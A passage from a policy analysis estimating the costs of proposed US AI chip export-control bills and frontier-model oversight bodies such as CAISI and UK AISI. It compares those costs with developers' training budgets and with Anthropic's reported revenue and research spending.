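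The finding also excludes lost sales. CBO expects BIS to deny more licences under the bill, but it doesn't count exporters' lost income as a mandate cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) does count lost income, because that bill would ban some transactions that companies can now carry out freely. Two bills can therefore both fall "under the threshold" even though CBO counted different things for each.

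H.R. 8283, which sometimes appears beside the chip bills, deals with the copying of AI models rather than chip reporting. It would require federal agencies to identify foreign groups that illicitly obtain technical details of American AI models in order to copy them, warn the models' owners, and apply export controls and sanctions to the groups. CBO expects the bill to need five new employees, half as many as the Chip Security Act, but to cost $35 million over 2026–2031, almost three times as much. At $240,000 a year each, five employees would cost about $6 million over five years. Most of the rest presumably pays for the online platforms that agencies would use to share the warnings. CBO put the private cost well below the threshold because the bill would affect few people or companies.

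By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. In November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, with support from both parties, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the final defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century. In 2025, however, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got a different chip measure removed from that year's bill.

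The final wording was not yet public. Eastland's sources said it had changed little and would let Commerce choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring. The cost to exporters will depend mainly on which one Commerce chooses in regulations it has not yet written.

### The cost of an order of 100,000 chips

No published estimate seems to give the cost of verifying one chip's location, but an example can show the scale. Suppose a company outside the United States orders 100,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, for a total of $3 billion. An order of that size is realistic. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 150,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, though none had shipped by then.

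The example applies each kind of duty to the same order, as if the 2024 rule had covered the buyer:

- **Buyer's report.** The low figure uses Commerce's 333 hours at $300, and the high figure uses Claude's 1,140 hours at $1,200. Both cover one year, because a buyer with no new activity would then only have to confirm that fact.
- **Seller's report.** The seller spends 200 hours on the report at $300 an hour. It also spends one minute checking each serial number, at the official wage of $56.40 an hour.
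- **Location software.** Twenty engineers, at $750,000 a year each, maintain the software for one million exported chips a year, which adds $15 to the cost of each chip. Every year 1% of the chips fail a check, and staff spend two hours at $300 an hour investigating each failure. The chips stay in use for five years.
- **Site visits.** Four people spend ten days at each of five data centres, twice a year for five years. They cost $2,000 a day each, including travel.
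- **Extra hardware.** The manufacturer adds a $100 security component to every chip.

| Duty | Cost for the order | Cost per chip | Share of purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's report, low | $100,000 | $1.00 | 0.003% |
| Buyer's report, high | $1.37 million | $13.68 | 0.05% |
| Seller's report | $154,000 | $1.54 | 0.005% |
| Location software, five years | $4.5 million | $45 | 0.15% |
| Site visits, five years | $4 million | $40 | 0.13% |
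| Extra hardware | $10 million | $100 | 0.33% |

A report by the buyer or seller costs almost nothing per chip because it covers the whole order. That would hardly change even if each report took as many hours as industry groups would consider realistic. A report would have to cost $30 million, or 100,000 hours at the in-house rate, to reach 1% of the purchase price.

Location checks are more expensive because the work grows with the number of chips and continues after delivery. The cost depends most on how often chips fail a check for an innocent reason, such as maintenance or a slow network. If 10% of chips failed this way each year instead of 1%, the cost would rise to $315 per chip, slightly more than 1% of the chip's price. With one million chips exported each year, exporters and their customers would eventually spend $315 million a year. That is well above the $214 million threshold,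 but CBO would not count most of the spending because it would come from licence conditions.

Nobody has yet demonstrated a low failure rate on a large scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Convergence Analysis was more sympathetic to tracking, but it also doubted security features built into the chips, because they would be hard to implement and users could probably bypass them. Site visits avoid the technical problem, but people can move chips between visits.

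A delay could cost more than any of these measures. If a new licence condition held up the shipment for a month, and the buyer had borrowed the $3 billion at 6% a year, that month's interest would be $15 million, or $150 per chip.

The Townhall article, by a former congressman, focuses more on lost customers. He compares the bills to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after which foreign manufacturers advertised satellites with no American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case shows that buyers may avoid a supplier whose products come with heavy restrictions. Huawei's sales are weaker evidence about location checks, because Chinese companies already had trouble buying the best American chips.

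Nvidia has since made part of the cost harder to attribute to the law. On November 30, 2026, it announced that customers outside the United States that rent out computing power would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits, according to Eastland. If Nvidia would keep this requirement without the Chip Security Act, the Act adds almost nothing to what location software costs for those customers. But Nvidia made the announcement three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate about its export controls, while Congress was deciding whether to make tracking compulsory. An estimator could reasonably doubt that Nvidia would keep the policy if the bill failed. If it would not, the full $45 per chip is a cost of the law.

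## What governments spend on oversight, and what it would take

Chip controls would need only about ten more federal employees. Testing frontier models and reading developers' reports takes larger, more specialized teams, and governments spend widely different amounts on these teams. The main American team received $10 million in fiscal 2026. Proposals to expand it range from $20 million to $155 million a year, largely because they differ in the work the team would do.

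### Current budgets

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created the center as the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Most budget documents still call it CAISI.

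| Body | Yearly money | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million for fiscal 2026, or about $15 million with a loan | Testing models and writing standards |
| UK AISI | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30 | Testing models and safety research |
| European AI Office | No separate figure | Supervising general-purpose models under the AI Act |
| California's Department of Justice | About $2 million, estimated from a draft of SB 53 | Enforcing the law |
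| New York's new office | No figure yet | Administering the RAISE Act |

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 total at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received from a federal technology fund over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

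The administration asked for much more for CAISI in fiscal 2027. IFP puts the request at $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, puts it at $28 million, up from $11 million. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

Congress had not enacted a 2027 figure by early December 2026. In May, the House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the funding bill by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). Gates and Szakal list $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories in that bill but no separate line for CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its text on November 12. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026), lists $1.1 billion for NIST and also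 has no figure for CAISI.

Congress had passed none of its regular funding bills when the fiscal year began on October 1, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, and such laws usually keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level. But the technology loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so CAISI may have started the new fiscal year with about a third less money than it had the year before.

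Britain spends far more. Its science department, DSIT, planned £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which it says will maintain current operations (DSIT 2025). At 2% inflation, £60 million would buy about 6% less in the last of those four years than in the first. The money comes from the department's research budget, and the department warns that it may move funds between years.

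Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets give different ratios but don't conflict, because each matches a different pair of figures. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which matches $10 million against £60 million (roughly $80 million). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding, which matches £66 million against $15 million. It also reports that UK AISI has more than three times the staff.

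The European AI Office's spending on oversight is harder to estimate because the office is part of the European Commission, and no separate budget for its supervision of frontier models appears to be public. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, but many of them promote AI research and adoption. The office offered €9.08 million for outside help with risk assessment, about as much as Congress gives CAISI in a year, though the contracts may run longer than a year.

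The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), a fiscal analysis of the bill as it stood that July, has the best figures for California. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on outside consultants and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists. That version of the bill required the department to review incident reports and, from 2030, receive summaries of yearly audits. Under the final law, incident reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and audits are not required, so part of the cost has disappeared and part has moved to another agency.

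The analysis also lists $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, the public computing service. Including it would more than double the yearly cost of oversight, but CalCompute has no oversight role. Other costs have no estimate, including the Labor Commissioner's work on whistleblower cases and the total for court time, which costs about $1,000 per hour of courtroom use.

The law probably covers five to eight companies, so $2 million a year comes to $250,000 to $400,000 per company. Using the hours and in-house rate above, a developer's own paperwork for California and New York would cost about the same in later years, at $240,000 to $426,000. A law that only requires documents may therefore cost the government about as much as it costs the companies.

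### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP's estimate from May 2026 is the most detailed public attempt to work out what CAISI needs. It starts from the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a policy document from July 2025, assigned to CAISI. IFP divided this into four areas and estimated the staff for each:

- Bringing AI experts into government would cost $3.5 million a year.
- Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million.
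- Monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations would cost $13.7 million.
- Sharing findings, working on international standards and coordinating with industry would cost $10.2 million.

The cost of each employee comes from the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, $195,200 a year. IFP multiplied this by 1.8 for benefits and internal operations, based on NIST's own ratio, and got about $350,000. It then added leaders and support staff, 10% for other overhead, 10% of the new subtotal for contractors and 8% of the same subtotal for compute:

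**Total = staff cost × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = staff cost × 1.298**

IFP puts the annual budget at $26 million for a "limited" CAISI that could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, and $84 million for an "equipped" one that could do everything in the plan. Working backwards from those totals gives the implied staff and other spending.

| | Limited | Equipped |
|---|---|---|
| Implied staff at $350,000 each | 57 | 185 |
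| Staff cost | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Other overhead | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Contractors | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Compute | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Total | $26.0 million | $84.0 million |

IFP's higher total, $84 million, is slightly more than its written method supports. The four areas add up to $51.9 million with unrounded figures, or $52.0 million as published, which pays for about 149 people. IFP assumed one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which would bring the total to $74 million to $79 million. Reaching $84 million would take about one support employee for every four technical staff. IFP describes $84 million as an upper figure, so the difference may reflect a more generous allowance for managers.

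IFP calculates every other cost as a percentage of staff cost, so an error in pay changes the total by the same proportion. It applied one salary to everyone, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. A researcher at a frontier developer costs $750,000 a year in the middle case above, more than twice IFP's figure. If CAISI had to spend $464,000 per person, as the auditing nonprofit AVERI budgeted, the equipped version would cost about $111 million.

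Federal pay rules make a large pay increase unlikely, so vacant posts are the more realistic problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. He wants to recruit them for temporary tours of duty. That might fill the posts, but frequent turnover would mean more recruiting and training, which IFP doesn't price separately.

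IFP also expects most of the engineering to come early, because it thinks finished tests can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic, since models improve quickly and evaluators already have to build harder tests to keep up. If CAISI had to replace its tests every year or two, spending on developing evaluations and standards would stay near its initial $24.6 million, and fewer staff could move on to running the tests.

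IFP consulted members of leading evaluation organizations and compared its staffing estimate with UK AISI's staffing. These are sensible sources, though some evaluation organizations could receive part of the $7.1 million for contractors.

IFP's comparison with Britain is less useful. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. But British public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending is about $7 trillion, so matching the share that goes to UK AISI would cost roughly $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending. Either way, the number of models to test doesn't depend on the size of a government's total budget, much of which goes to things like pensions.

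### Whether 8% is enough for compute

IFP's compute allowance is about nine cents for every dollar of staff cost. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used almost two dollars of compute for every dollar of staff time, at the day rate assumed above. An investigation is an extreme case, since CAISI's staff also write standards and brief officials, which takes little computing power. The number of models CAISI must test is a better guide to how much compute it needs.

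Suppose eight large developers each release four frontier models a year and CAISI tests all 32. The table replaces IFP's allowance with the three compute costs from the per-model estimate and leaves the rest of the equipped budget unchanged.

| Compute for each model | Compute for 32 models | Total budget | Compute as a share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36,000 (low case) | $1.2 million | $79 million | 1% |
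| $178,000 (IFP's allowance) | $5.7 million | $84 million | 7% |
| $400,000 (middle case) | $12.8 million | $91 million | 14% |
| $1.6 million (high case) | $51.2 million | $130 million | 40% |

The allowance would easily pay for repeated runs of general benchmarks. It would cover less than half the compute needed to test every model to the middle case's standard, but funding the rest would add only about 8% to the total budget. Testing to the high case's standard would add more than half to the total budget. A limited CAISI would have about $56,000 for each model, enough for the benchmarks but not for a serious search for dangerous behaviour.

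These figures leave out foreign models, which IFP also wants CAISI to test. When a model's weights are public, CAISI can run it without the developer's help but has to find the hardware. American developers might give CAISI free access to their models, as OpenAI did for METR, and the public budget would then not have to cover the cost of using them.

A compute allowance set as a fixed percentage of staff cost would also be too small if tests became much more expensive. If the compute cost of each test doubled every year, the middle case's $12.8 million would pass $100 million after three years, while IFP's allowance would rise only with pay and staff numbers. CAISI could test fewer models or use cheaper methods, so its budget might not rise that far. But an estimate should calculate compute costs from the number and type of tests, as it would for a private audit.

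### Larger proposals

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes a bigger institution called CAISI+. It would employ 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Besides testing models, it would fund safety research and warn the president directly about AI emergencies.

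The main difference from IFP's estimate is the set-up cost, which IFP's does not include. Some of CAISI+'s tests would require a copy of a model's weights, and others would use secret information about nuclear weapons. The memo therefore proposes a computing facility, cut off from outside networks, that could resist attacks by foreign governments. It cites researchers who think 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. At the $30,000 a chip assumed above, 512 chips would cost about $15 million, so most of the set-up money would go to other things, presumably the building and its security.

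Spread over five years, the set-up cost adds $31 million to $55 million a year, for an annual total of $98 million to $210 million. The memo suggests saving money at first by using the Department of Energy's computers. Without a secure facility, CAISI would avoid the set-up cost, but it couldn't safely hold the model weights and so couldn't run the most revealing tests.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsored a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year. His bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a funding bill. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact amount. Transformer attributes the $20 million to a House rule that capped what the committee could authorize,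 so the figure isn't an estimate of what CAISI needs.

An earlier draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have authorized $100 million. According to Transformer, that draft also gave CAISI the job of licensing and overseeing the organizations that audit developers. IFP's $84 million doesn't include that work, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems in other industries, including aviation safety, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were serious or uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Stein and colleagues think advanced AI may fit that description. They recommend that public bodies run critical-risk tests that require access to a model's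 internal workings, and that private auditors under public supervision handle most checks of governance and security.

To estimate staffing, they took the number of people who worked on auditing at each public body and scaled it to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. For example, if a regulator had 1,000 auditing staff for a $100 billion industry, the equivalent for AI would be 250. They concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditing staff. At about $454,000 per employee, the average in IFP's equipped budget, 200 people would cost $91 million a year and 500 would cost $227 million.

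Stein and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in scaling by revenue and call their figures rough first approximations. If the industry's sales quadrupled, the estimated number of staff needed would too, even if the same few companies released the same number of models.

Estimating staff directly from the audit work gives a wider range. Stein and colleagues assume that some audits would need up to a dozen people for a single threat. If 12 people worked on each of the EU Code's four risks for 20 business days, one model would take about 4.4 staff-years, and testing 20 to 32 models a year would take 87 to 140 people. With eight experts per model, as in the middle case above, the same testing would take 15 to 23 people. Neither range includes the people who build the tests, write standards or manage the agency, so even the smaller teams would need a much larger institution around them.

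| Proposal | Yearly cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | CAISI's present work, with some improvement |
| IFP, limited | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27–28 million | More testing, including of Chinese models |
| IFP, equipped | $84 million | All of CAISI's work under the AI Action Plan |
| Obernolte | About $100 million | An expanded CAISI |
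| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Testing, research and emergency warnings, with a secure computing facility |
| Stein and colleagues | $91 million for 200 staff | Public audits of critical risks and supervision of private auditors |

The figures near $100 million cover different things, so they don't confirm one another. They do suggest that the administration's request would pay for little more than the limited version of CAISI. IFP points out that the request predates Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which greatly improved AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

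More money wouldn't give CAISI power to act on what it finds. No developer or federal agency has to follow its advice. Transformer reports that the government barely involved CAISI when it restricted some of Anthropic's models, even though CAISI appears to have tested one of them days earlier. If Congress gave CAISI powers to demand documents or enforce rules, CAISI would also need investigators and lawyers, and these estimates include little or no money for them.

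### Charging developers

Taxpayers pay for CAISI and UK AISI, but many regulators recover their costs from the companies they supervise. They can charge for each piece of work, such as an application or inspection, or divide their budgets among the companies through a levy.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, must by law recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates. In fiscal 2025 it charged $318 for each hour its staff spent on a licence or inspection. Yearly fees, which exceed $5 million for an operating power reactor, cover most of the rest.

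The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges fixed fees. In fiscal 2026, these were about $4.7 million to review a new drug application with clinical data and about $442,000 a year for each prescription drug product on the market. Industry fees pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs, and taxes pay for the rest.

The next table applies these methods to IFP's $84 million, assuming five to eight developers that each release four models a year.

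| Method | Charge |
|---|---|
| Equal yearly levy | $10.5–16.8 million for each developer |
| Fee for each new model | $2.6–4.2 million |
| Hourly fee | About $320 |

The hourly figure is the budget divided by the working hours of the 149 people in IFP's four areas of work, at 1,760 hours each. It nearly matches the NRC's rate, which also spreads overhead across the hours of staff who do the regulatory work. IFP's cost per person therefore looks reasonable for a federal regulator, though the match doesn't show that CAISI needs 149 people.

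Developers shouldn't necessarily pay the whole amount. Part of CAISI's job is to study Chinese models and advise other agencies, which benefits the public. If fees covered only monitoring and running evaluations, with a proportional share of overhead, they would need to raise about $22 million, or $2.8 million from each of eight developers. That amount still includes some work on foreign models.

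A fee for each new model gives developers a reason to describe a new model as an update to an old one. Hourly charges encourage developers to answer questions quickly, but they make the agency's income depend on how much work arrives. A levy provides steadier income, and lawmakers can base it on revenue so that smaller companies pay less. The FDA also charges small companies less, by waiving the application fee for their first drug.

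New York has chosen to fund its new office through a levy on large frontier developers, but the office doesn't appear to have published a budget or a schedule of charges. If it cost $2 million a year, as California's eight posts do, each developer would pay an average of $250,000 to $400,000 a year. An office that tested models itself would cost far more.

The case for charging developers is partly about fairness, since a handful of wealthy companies create the need for oversight. It is also practical, because a levy like New York's lets the office recover higher expenses from developers without competing with other programmes for tax money. CAISI's appropriation, by contrast, stayed at $10 million for three years while models improved rapidly, and its next increase is waiting for Congress to pass a funding bill. Companies may gain too. The FDA's fees came with targets for how quickly it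 reviews drugs, and a developer could easily think $4 million worth paying to avoid weeks of waiting.

CAISI would find it difficult to charge fees for its present work, however, because its testing of American companies' models is voluntary. A developer facing a bill for several million dollars could decline the test. Congress would have to make either the testing or the levy compulsory.

The main worry is that a regulator may become too close to the companies that fund it. Before Congress renews the FDA's drug fees every five years, the agency negotiates its review targets with the industry, which gives companies a regular chance to press for faster decisions. The problem could be worse in AI because so few companies would pay the fees. Each developer would supply 12.5% of the budget if eight split it equally, or 20% if five did. If a large developer left the market or fell below the legal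 threshold, the agency would have to raise the other developers' fees or cut staff.

A compulsory levy is still safer than letting developers hire their own auditors, because a developer can't replace its regulator. Lawmakers can further reduce developers' influence by fixing the levy formula in law and setting the agency's budget themselves. IFP supports a separate foundation through which companies and philanthropies could help fund NIST projects such as fellowships and partnerships. Such voluntary contributions are riskier than a levy because, if CAISI came to rely on them, a donor could withdraw its money after an unwelcome test result.

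Tax funding has its own risks. CAISI doesn't depend on developers for its budget, yet Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. According to ABC News, CAISI officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the government could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry.

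## Choosing what to compare the cost with

A large developer might spend anywhere from half a million dollars to more than $60 million a year on all these duties, depending on what the law requires and what the company already does. Either figure looks trivial compared with the price of a data centre, but much less so compared with the budget of a single model. Changing the denominator, the sum the cost is divided by, can change the percentage more than tenfold.

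### One model, five percentages

The Future Society estimated in a 2023 memo that complying with the draft Article 28b would have cost about €1.03 million ($1.1 million) for OpenAI's GPT-4. It put the investment in the model at €456.5 million, so the compliance cost would have been 0.22% of that investment.

Most of that investment is hardware. The memo assumes that OpenAI bought 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $12,500 each, and that chips make up 70% of the price of a training cluster. It attributes the cluster's full cost to GPT-4.

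Accountants usually amortize equipment, spreading its price over its working life. If a cluster lasts four years and a training run occupies it for three months, the run uses up one-sixteenth of it. One-sixteenth of the memo's hardware cost is about $28 million, and electricity adds $2 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same calculation in more detail. It multiplies the hours the chips worked by a depreciated hourly price, adds 23% for the network connecting them, and adds energy. It estimates about $40 million for GPT-4, and about $800 million to buy all the hardware, well above the memo's hardware cost.

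The table divides the same $1.1 million by five versions of what GPT-4 cost. As in the memo, each total includes the compliance cost.

| Cost of GPT-4 | Amount | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All the hardware, as Cottier and colleagues estimate it | $800 million | 0.14% |
| The Future Society's investment figure | $494 million | 0.22% |
| OpenAI's own round figure | $100 million | 1.1% |
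| Amortized hardware and energy, plus the memo's labour cost | $85 million | 1.3% |
| Amortized hardware and energy | $40 million | 2.7% |

The round figure comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, notes that he gave no details and may have included early experiments.

The Future Society considered amortized cost but rejected it, mainly because it saw capital as the limiting factor. A company has to pay for a cluster before it can train anything, and in 2023 cloud providers often had none large enough to rent. The 0.22% figure is therefore fair for judging whether the rule would have stopped a new company from building a model like GPT-4.

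The memo's percentage is a poor measure of how much the rule adds to the cost of each model. If OpenAI had trained a second model of the same size on the same chips, the memo's method would count only labour and energy as investment, about €43 million, because it has already charged the hardware to GPT-4. The same compliance bill would then rise to 2.3% of the total, even though the rule and the model were no different.

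The Future Society also argued that compliance is an investment because it improves a company's reputation and helps it sell to businesses. The memo is consistent in leaving out the lasting value of both compliance and chips. An estimator who spreads the cost of the chips should also spread the cost of compliance. If the €360,000 for documentation and quality management were spread over four models, GPT-4's compliance cost would fall to about $820,000, or 2.0% of the amortized total.

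### What counts as the cost of a model

Even the cost of "training a model" has no settled meaning, because it may or may not include the many experiments and discarded attempts that come before the final run. In early 2024, CNAS estimated that the final run of a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, and that earlier runs and experiments brought the total to around $100 million.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven rules for this count. They wrote them for laws that apply only above a certain development cost or amount of compute, but the first three also settle most of what belongs in a denominator:

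- Count everything technical that the developer spent on the project, including data preparation, abandoned versions and any larger model used as a teacher.
- Leave out open models and data that the developer got free from others. Regulators may still want to count material that the same developer released within the previous six months or so, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model to get it off the books.
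- Let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, if it doesn't also make the model more capable.

The other four rules allow reasonable estimates, require an itemized report that an auditor can check, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and call for regular updates. Casper and colleagues exclude labour and hardware purchases, so a percentage calculated under their rules isn't comparable with the memo's.

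Comparing compliance costs with an incomplete development cost can make them look too large. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its model DeepSeek-V3, but that figure excluded the cost of R1, a stronger model that helped to train it. The $3 million middle case for complying with the EU Code would be half of $6 million.

A hypothetical developer spends $50 million on a final training run, $150 million on experiments and failed runs, $60 million on a teacher model, $10 million on training the model to refuse criminal requests, and $100 million on staff. If compliance costs $3 million, that is 6% of the cost of the final run, 1.2% of the $260 million that the rules would count, and 0.8% of the full $370 million.

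Developers have reason to prefer the narrowest count of what goes into developing a model, because a low figure can keep the model below a legal threshold and makes any compliance cost look large by comparison. Their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, has recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole. Supporters of regulation, such as The Future Society, have an incentive to prefer a broader count, which makes compliance costs look smaller.

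### Training runs in 2026 and the compute threshold

Estimators often update an old training cost by assuming steady growth. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the largest models, at cloud rental prices, had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, GPT-4's training cost of $40 million in 2023 would become $625 million by 2026.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that many recent frontier models cost much less. In a statement to the writer Ethan Mollick, reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and used less than 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had also used less than 10^26. According to *backslashN's Shortform*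 (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, these include some that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. The post adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. A commenter there guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

A run of exactly 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, assuming H100 chips rent for $2 an hour. At 10^15 operations a second, and usefully busy 40% of the time, the chips would need about 69 million chip-hours. The middle case for one model, $3 million, is about 2% of the run's cost, and the high case, $25.4 million, is 18%. Against The Future Society's investment figure for a model of the same size, the two cases came to 0.14% and 1.2%.

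Compliance looks most expensive when compared with the cost of a training run, and it may come to look even more expensive. CNAS calculated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about a thousandfold every five years. Testing doesn't become cheaper in the same way, because evaluators have to look for dangerous abilities no matter how little the model cost to train.

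The memo's method doesn't account for this, since it lengthens testing only when compute rises. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, reports, for example, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but the later model scored 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability, compared with 130 for the earlier one. Reinforcement learning can produce gains like that without a larger first stage, and the later model would need harder tests.

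Kaplan's disclosure also changes the cost per covered model. In California and New York, only models trained with more than 10^26 operations need a transparency report, but most of a large developer's other paperwork continues however many such models it has. The table uses the later-year hours and $300 rate from the staff-time estimate above.

| Covered models in the year | Paperwork for the year | Paperwork per covered model |
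|---|---|---|
| Four | $240,000–$426,000 | $60,000–$107,000 |
| One | $204,000–$336,000 | $204,000–$336,000 |

The developer with one covered model spends up to a fifth less in total, but its cost per covered model is more than three times as high. An analyst who reported only the cost per covered model could conclude that the law had become more burdensome when it had become lighter. A developer that never started a run above 10^26 would owe nothing under either law.

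Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models, and that the company has proposed 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thinks it trains models more efficiently. Each additional model covered would need a transparency report, which costs $12,000 to $30,000 at the rates above. If the law also required outside testing, that could add about $1 million for each model tested.

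### Research, capital spending, revenue and profit

A company's yearly accounts offer larger denominators, and these need a yearly cost. Three totals, built from the earlier estimates, cover most of the range for a developer that releases four frontier models a year:

- **Low, $0.5 million.** The developer would have done all its testing anyway, so it pays only for 800 hours of state paperwork and $250,000 towards New York's new office.
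- **Middle, $8 million.** It tests all four models to the middle case's standard, with outside evaluation for one of them, and pays about $300,000 to New York.
- **High, $63 million.** It does the same work at the high case's prices and quantities, which costs about $50 million. It also pays $12.8 million for a resident audit team and $400,000 to New York.

None of them includes security, changes to the model or delay.

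Anthropic's listing documents from autumn 2026 contain the best public figures for a frontier developer. The next table compares its accounts with the middle cost of $8 million.

| Denominator | Anthropic's figure | $8 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, third quarter of 2026 | Loss of $567 million | No meaningful share |
| Operating profit, second quarter × 4 | $3.9 billion | 0.2% |
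| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 0.17% |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 × 2 | $11.9 billion | 0.07% |
| Revenue, 12 months to September 2026 | $35 billion | 0.02% |
| Annualized revenue, third quarter × 4 | $68 billion | 0.01% |

**Research spending** is the right comparison for anyone who wants to know whether a rule takes resources away from building better models, as researchers and developers tend to. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use and $2.38 billion on serving customers. Total research spending was higher, because the estimate leaves out researchers' pay.

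It is also already out of date. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, almost $10 billion of it in the third quarter.

People who worry that paperwork will crowd out real safety research can compare the compliance cost with spending on safety compute. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that safety work used 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026. If that week was typical, safety compute costs roughly $700 million a year, and the middle compliance cost is about 1% of that. One week is little evidence, though, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* warns that the figures would change if developers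 coordinated on slowing down.

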